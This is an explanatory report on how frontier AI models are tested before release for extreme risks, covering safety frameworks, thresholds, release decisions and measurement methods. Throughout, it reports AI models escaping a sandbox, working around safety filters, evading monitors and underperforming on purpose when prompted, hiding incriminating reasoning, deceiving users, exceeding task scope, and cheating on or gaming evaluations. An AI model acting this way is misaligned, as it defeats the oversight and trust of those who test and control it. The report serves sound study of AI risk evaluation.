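# Pre-release testing of frontier AI models for extreme risks in the West and China

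## What pre-release testing is and how it began

Pre-release testing for extreme risks means checking, before the public can use a powerful AI model, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer networks, or could escape human control. Developers do most of this testing on their own models, and use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Government institutes and independent organisations test some models too. In early 2023 such testing amounted to little more than a few experiments on two models, but by 2026 a single American release could come with a report of more than 200 pages.

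Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. They can write code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. Exact definitions differ. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) focuses on models that roughly match or exceed the best existing ones and also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) includes only models that plausibly have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model when society's defences improve.

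An extreme risk is a risk of mass casualties, severe damage to critical systems, or loss of human control over AI. Shevlane and colleagues put the scale at roughly tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. They left out the harm a model does by performing an important job badly, which ordinary accuracy tests address. They also left out harms that depend mostly on how AI interacts with the wider economy and society, which testing the model reveals little about.

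A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable extreme harm. Developers need such tests because a model's abilities emerge in training, and developers can miss some of them. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities worth testing, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception, political strategy and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns money and buys computing power. Companies have settled on a shorter list. Their most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

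*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on practice among the industry body's members, describes three common test designs. The least demanding compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe, so it is unreliable if that judgment was wrong. A bottleneck assessment targets a particular skill that experts think most would-be attackers need but lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures correctly. It misleads if the experts chose the wrong skill. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure the difference, or uplift. A simulation doesn't depend on identifying the right bottleneck, but it takes far more people and time.

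### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Shevlane and colleagues separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. Developers also test whether safeguards work. These are the refusal training, filters and access limits meant to stop people misusing a capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains cyberattack results from all three kinds of test for one model.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. To test tendency, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and left them the option of attacking the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried it. To test safeguards, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of those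 requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses automated filters and account monitoring to catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

Test results about a model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards need to be kept apart. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may score badly on a biology test even if it could answer correctly, so testers want a helpful-only version, a copy without refusal training. A high ability score also does not settle whether a release is safe. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. The case for releasing such a model rests on evidence about its tendencies and safeguards.

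Evidence of how a model will behave is harder to get. One success shows that a model has an ability, but no number of clean runs shows that it will behave well in situations nobody thought to test. Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of tendency to be the hardest to build. They noted that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. Astra's clean record has the same limit, because a model that recognised the bait as a test would probably have left it alone too.

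### From training run to public access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are one model under two names. Its release process is fairly typical of American practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the steps. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. The company saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training, and also had a helpful-only version. Most of the published results come from the final checkpoint.

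Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It judged the model to be well below its own researchers and engineers at AI research. Staff were meanwhile using the model for their work, and monitoring of this use found it working around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Shevlane and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a highly capable model might need testing even before internal use.

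Outside testers received versions of the model trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both, and their findings informed the launch decision. METR's results on AI research agreed with Anthropic's. One outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

The decisions that followed included limits on access and use, as well as delays. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters but some of those safeguards relaxed, went only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic had decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development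 and release while it strengthened protections, and planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first.

Testing can also influence a model before it is finished. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models before a large training run, forecast what the new model would be able to do, and repeat the tests at intervals during training, so that a bad result could delay or stop the run. OpenAI did pause certain training in 2026, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and it did not restart one large run until 28 August. But the trigger was an incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Testing also continues after release, because users find new uses and new ways of prompting, and developers update the model.

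Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for testing by developers, who know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. Government testers include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a US centre within the standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that UK AISI tested the cyber abilities and safeguards of the preceding model in Anthropic's line. Independent organisations such as METR don't sell their own models, but they usually need a developer's permission to test one before release. The developer normally makes the final decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

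### Hosted and open-weight models

Fable and Astra are hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls and which users reach over the internet, so the developer can change or withdraw them. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had altered one of the model's safeguards, a filter that limits help with building other frontier models. All access to the model stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive. By 24 July, Fable 5 was again Anthropic's most capable general-access model, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

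None of this is possible with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are major suppliers of these models, and Meta and OpenAI have also released some. Websites that host the weights can take them down, which hinders casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that copies survive elsewhere and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Users can also remove the safeguards, for instance with a little further training.

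This changes which test results matter most. A developer can reasonably argue for hosting a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards hold and staff can repair them when they fail. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the tests have to establish before the upload what the model can do without them. Shevlane and colleagues recommended widening access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates. An open-weight developer can do that only before publishing the weights, by first offering the model as a hosted service.

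One way to judge an open release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of models and tools already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. They also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model today may well appear in an open-weight one fairly soon. But open weights also let outsiders, including foreign governments, test a model without asking its developer.

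### How the practice began

At the start of 2023, safety tests of language models mostly measured bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the copying of copyrighted text. But ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the GPT-4 test, ARC Evals used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and red teamers, who act as adversaries, also tested whether GPT-4 could carry out cyber operations and buy certain chemicals.

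Shevlane and colleagues published their paper that May. Its 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's main contribution was a plan for using test results to make decisions about training, release, security and public reporting. It acknowledged that the plan could fail in several ways. Testers might not foresee how a model would cause harm, or an ability might appear only in models larger than those tested. Developers might train models to pass known tests, much as Volkswagen had gamed its emissions tests. Good results might also create false confidence.

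Companies voluntarily adopted parts of the plan. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* reports that on 21 July 2023 seven American developers made promises to the White House, which included ensuring that products were safe before introducing them. In September Anthropic issued the first safety framework, a published policy linking test results to safeguards and release decisions, following an idea METR had proposed that year. OpenAI adopted its own framework by the end of the year.

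Governments became involved in testing in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Out-Law News reported that they agreed there to build public testing capacity and to work on shared standards in the future. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which was to test models in collaboration with participating developers.

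The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, and Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese one. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set out when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but the Chinese government did not join them, Freshfields noted.

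According to MLex (2025), two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments in February 2025 along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published safety frameworks, none from the three Chinese signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also included Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among those that had not yet published one. A company without a published framework may still run tests, and 17 Chinese companies had made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

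By early 2026, testing had begun to change how companies released their models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to require parts of it by law. The tests had also become harder to trust, because models more often distinguished them from real use and exploited loopholes in them.

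## Capability thresholds and release decisions

Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed in December 2025 contain them. Most developers describe the levels in words, so someone has to judge whether test scores show that a model would give "meaningful" help with a weapon.

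### How a threshold is built

Developers start from a threat model, a plausible route by which an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. In one of Meta's scenarios, a small group with low or moderate skills becomes able to carry out complex biological laboratory work. Developers then work out which abilities a model would need to make such a scenario possible. Google DeepMind looks for the minimal set of abilities that each route requires.

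Testers can't stage a catastrophe to see whether a model could help cause one, so they need a measurable stand-in for that ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the stand-ins included trials of how much the model helped novices and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. Most stand-ins are easier than the real task. For example, answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. A model that fails them therefore probably lacks the dangerous ability, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring it out, but a model that passes may or may not have it.

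Developers test at intervals, so they also want a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company found within a year that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and it relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, a score on early-warning tests that signals that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of testing. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, crossed the alert threshold for cyberattack, but Google judged that it had not reached the dangerous level.

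OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels that trigger safeguards, High and Critical, which differ mostly in when the safeguards are required. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs them while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. Of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, nine contained conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

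### The main frameworks

OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or can plan and carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal.

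*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that a High rating in biology or cybersecurity triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ratings, and had to work out many of them in the summer of 2026, when it already had a model that might warrant that rating.

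Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.3 in May 2026. The 2025 version had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had experts. The current policy has a threshold for producing novel chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic revised in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern".

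Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches if it doubles the pace of progress, compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not its researchers' productivity. A tool could double each researcher's output but speed up the field much less, because experiments also need computing power.

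Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, groups them into three sets, covering misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The misuse set includes harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable threshold.

Meta's 2025 framework sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, and Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce that risk. The lower tiers depend on how much the model would help someone towards such a scenario. Meta's tiers take account of safeguards, and Meta will not release a high-risk model until safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. OpenAI's High rating describes a model's capability, so safeguards do not lower it.

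xAI uses numbers. Its August 2025 framework allows release if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, about weapons for example, and lies in fewer than half of the cases in a public honesty test called MASK. Anyone with the test can check such limits, which is a real advantage over "meaningful" uplift. But they measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on. A model could stay under the one-in-20 limit while being extremely capable, and a new jailbreak could then expose all of that ability. METR also found no commitment from xAI to elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and no schedule for testing.

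The most developed Chinese counterpart, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, comes from outside the large commercial developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published it in July 2025. In the framework, yellow lines are early-warning indicators and red lines mark risks classed as intolerable. These thresholds divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continued monitoring. The yellow zone calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and the red zone calls for suspending development, release or both.

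Assessors place a model in a zone by considering together the environment in which it will run, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. The environment includes the model's tools and permissions. The source might be a criminal or the model's own tendencies. In principle, a model could therefore change zone when someone connects it to laboratory equipment, even if its abilities stayed the same. This method suits hosted services better than open weights, for which assessors would have to assume the worst plausible environment.

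The yellow line serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert threshold, and the red zone's response is as strict as any in the American frameworks. The laboratory can apply the Shanghai framework to its own models and test other developers' models against it, but the companies that release China's most widely used models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have no duty to act on the results.

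### One finding, several labels

The companies' labels are hard to compare, even where the underlying evidence is similar. METR's review includes five similarly worded thresholds that cover either biological weapons or a wider range of weapons.

| Developer and level | Who gets help | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Not stated |
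| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Causing additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | People with, for example, a science education | Developing and delivering a known weapon | Not stated |
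| Meta, first outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Using known weapons of medium impact | What the model "uniquely" enables |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the experts needed for a novel one. Under OpenAI's wording, that capability is High, and clearly not the first kind of Critical. Under Microsoft's, it is also High, but could be Critical if the assessors regard the person as low-skilled. Google DeepMind's assessors would also have to estimate how much expected harm the help adds at severe scale, and might well conclude that the model had not reached the company's threshold. Meta's assessors would ask whether people could do the same thing without the model, and the answer could change whenever a competitor released a similar model.

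The choice of baseline matters more over time. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread, so the spread of other AI models doesn't make a new one look safer. A developer that used today's tools as the baseline would measure only each model's marginal risk, and small increases could add up without any single model reaching the threshold.

How a company handles uncertainty also affects the label. Google can report that a model has passed an alert threshold but remains below the critical level. OpenAI has no separate warning label, so it treats a model as High when it cannot be confident that the model is below that level. It first did this for cybersecurity in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro came out. The two labels alone don't show which model was better at cyberattacks.

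### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers increasingly apply safeguards before they know that a model needs them. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer clearly rule out from its tests that the model had reached CBRN-3. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its highest level, Critical, in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. OpenAI announced this on 7 August, the day after it reached the conclusion.

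OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to all of its work as an agent, including in training and tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If a critical security breach seems likely, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

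OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. If the company had waited for that confirmation before tightening controls, its staff would have trained and used a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. The best argument for the rule is that proof of a dangerous ability takes time to gather, and the danger inside the company begins before the proof is complete.

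The rule also gives some protection against tests that underestimate a model, which can happen because testers did not find the right prompts or tools or because the model held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Nobody has shown that it did this unprompted in the tests that set its rating, but a low score from such a model is less reassuring than it would once have been.

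The rule can't establish whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company decides what is sufficient. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating. The case for release had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Some of the evidence was good. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

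Monitoring was one of the main protections against unauthorised actions, but it had become less reliable. Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some sabotage tests, it evaded the monitors when testers asked it to. OpenAI responded that these tests were adversarial and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a reasonable argument for preferring Astra to Sol, but a weaker one for concluding that a model with much greater ability to attack computer systems was safe enough to release.

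The rule doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to rule out a crossing, and developers have less reason to treat uncertain cases as crossings when the required response is demanding. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document, arguing that Anthropic had identified and reduced the main risks from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic therefore did much of what the threshold requires without classifying the model as having crossed it. This is defensible, but readers who look only at the classification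 will miss how close the decision was.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Who can overrule a test

No test result automatically binds a company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The executives responsible for the company's revenue can therefore require weaker or stricter safeguards than the advisers recommend, subject to the board.

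Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final judgement on thresholds to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can now ask for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers let it inspect and question a decision, but not veto a release.

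METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks it reviewed, but it counted plans for internal oversight as well as outside checks. Developers can also change their frameworks, as Anthropic and OpenAI have each done several times. The most important change of 2026 concerned what happens when safeguards aren't ready.

### The weaker pledges to pause

Anthropic's central promise in its original 2023 policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous abilities, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the relevant threshold, or if stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment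 had confirmed that they were adequate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to the benefits and shortcomings it had seen in more than two years of using the policy. Its main argument for the change was that if one careful developer stopped while competitors continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish roadmaps with safety goals, and reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models.

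In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company is already free to stop work on its own product. The original promise was valuable because it committed Anthropic before it knew how much it would lose by pausing. The competitive argument has force, particularly against a long pause by a single company. It is a weaker reason for giving up short pauses, which may delay a developer by a few weeks and give it time to repair a specific safeguard.

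A year earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on what competitors did. In its April 2025 framework, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Such a clause protects a company from losing business to a reckless rival, but if several companies have one, the first to lower its standards allows the others to do the same.

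OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in 2026. Alongside that summer's training pauses, it promised a broader approach than the existing framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

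### The model OpenAI did not release

The same day, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, including "laziness", or doing less work than a task needs. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users (Egypt Independent, *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’*, 2026, reprinted from CNN). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company saw high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what people had asked without checking back.

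This is one of the clearest public cases of tests stopping a release, and the reasons Jain gave concerned the model's tendencies, not a new level of dangerous ability. OpenAI had already released a model with Critical cyber ability that month, GPT-6 Astra, arguing in part that it stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. A successor that did worse on this would have undermined that argument, even if it was no better at cyberattack. Jain's description also suggests a trade-off in training, since a model that works harder to finish a task may be more willing to exceed its instructions.

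Outsiders can learn less from the decision than they could have. In the statement, Jain gave no scores and didn't say what standard the model had to meet, so they can't tell how far it fell short or whether another company would have released it. OpenAI was also under little commercial pressure to release this particular model, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and said it would continue to release others.

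Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI could have made the opposite choice through the same internal process, and the public might never have learned that the result was close.

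## How testers measure a model's full ability

Passing a well-made test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different prompts, tools or computing power. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, reports a small example. CAISI ran mathematics problems using a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, a final answer and its confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

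Elicitation means closing such gaps, and testers have to decide how much of it to do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort that relevant attackers could realistically make. That means separating failures that anyone could fix with a better prompt from failures that reflect a limit of the model. Prompting methods and tools also improve after a release, often quickly, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin for this or giving each result an expiry date. An expiry date helps less with an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw it.

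### Which version to test

A model changes during training, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next. OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage, shows how large the changes can be. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that during initial training on text, the model remarked that it was in a test only about 1% of the time. The rate rose substantially when developers trained the model on example answers, collapsed when they trained it on preferences between answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. A tester who had only the checkpoint from after preference training would have underestimated how often the final model remarks on being tested. Such remarks are a tendency rather than an ability, and abilities may well change more smoothly.

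Testers also choose between a helpful-only version of the model, which refuses fewer requests, and the version the public will use. Forum members keep versions with reduced refusals for testing because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals. Members sometimes train these versions further in the dangerous skill. The public version is the right one for testing safeguards.

Outside testers often work with models that have only some of their safeguards removed. CAISI ran its ability tests on American models with their external filters switched off but their refusal training intact. It also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place. Refusals could therefore have lowered some scores. They probably didn't lower the cyberattack scores much, since GLM-5.2 never refused in a check on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into attacks.

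Compressing a model can weaken it. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seemed to serve a compressed version to users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a mistake in its own set-up had weakened the model.

### Tools, reasoning and budgets

To carry out a long task, a model needs agent software, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI gives every model much the same basic agent. This makes comparisons fairer, but a developer or attacker who builds an agent around one model may draw out more of that model's ability. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and CAISI thinks this is probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. Scores from different testers are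 therefore hard to compare, even on the same test.

Access matters too. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes running cyber tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

Most recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often set how long. Bengio and colleagues report that the extra computing power used for this reasoning brings particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. A test at a low setting can therefore miss an ability that a user could reach by changing one option. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting.

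Testers also cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On several tests, CAISI set the cap at 500,000 or a million tokens and counted text the model reads for less than text it writes. NIST allowed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, 100 million tokens and ten attempts at a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. More tokens would probably not have helped a model that stopped making progress long before its limit. But if a model was still advancing when its tokens ran out, the score mostly reflects the tester's budget, and a well-funded attacker could go further.

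### How many attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if someone runs it often enough. Testers estimate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If they run n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of selections that contain no success, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the share with at least one.

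Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts. Its pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%. Of the 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the 16 attempts, 91 (5%) leave out both successes, so its pass@12 is 95%. A developer could honestly report either that the model fails seven times in eight or that it nearly always succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

The best choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, depends on the attack. Someone trying to break into a computer can often retry easily and can see when an attempt has worked, so a high k is realistic. A low k is more realistic for laboratory work, where each attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials, and a failure may be hard to recognise.

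Two successes are also weak evidence. A model with a true success rate of 5% would get two or more successes in 16 attempts about a fifth of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts would be 46%, far below the estimated 95%. Testers who want to report a result for a high k need to run many more than k attempts, which costs more.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Different tests have different difficulties, so a plain average of percentages doesn't mean much. CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is:

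p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For its overall scale, it used results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI can estimate a model's standing even when the model hasn't taken every test, because the tests it did take allow comparison with other models.

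On the published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. A model that solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty has odds of 1 to 1. A 400-point gain raises its odds to 10 to 1, a success rate of about 91%. Another 400 points raise them to 100 to 1, or about 99%. The two gains in ability are equal, but the success rate rises by 41 percentage points the first time and only 8 the second, so progress would seem to have slowed to someone looking only at percentages.

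A single score can also obscure a model's unusual strengths, because the method assumes that tasks which are hard for one model are hard for the rest. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber ability. Neither scale defines a threshold above which a model is dangerous, and neither can correct for weak elicitation in the underlying tests.

### Contaminated and saturated tests

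A test is contaminated if the model has already been exposed to its questions or answers, usually because they were on the public web when the developer collected training data. Testers usually guard against this by using private tests. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had never published. Contamination of the public tests is a plausible reason for the difference, but the private test also involved a different kind of work, translating whole programs between programming languages.

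LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found a similar gap. Kimi K3's public coding scores were close to those of the best American models, but it performed only about as well as Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's own biology tests. Coding and biology are different skills, so the gap alone proves little. The model's reasoning gives stronger evidence. Across 2,544 runs, LatchBio saw it repeatedly try to work out what a "grader" wanted, even in tasks that had no grader. This looks like a habit from training on graded tasks, and it may help less in real work.

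A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In one analysis of cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

Contamination and cheating usually make a model look more able than it is. Overestimating a dangerous ability seems safer than underestimating it, since it leads to extra safeguards. But if contamination inflated the score of an older model that a developer uses as its safe baseline, a stronger successor can appear no more dangerous. Contamination can also affect tests of behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, reports that models score as safer after training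 on texts that describe how evaluations work, even if they haven't seen the questions.

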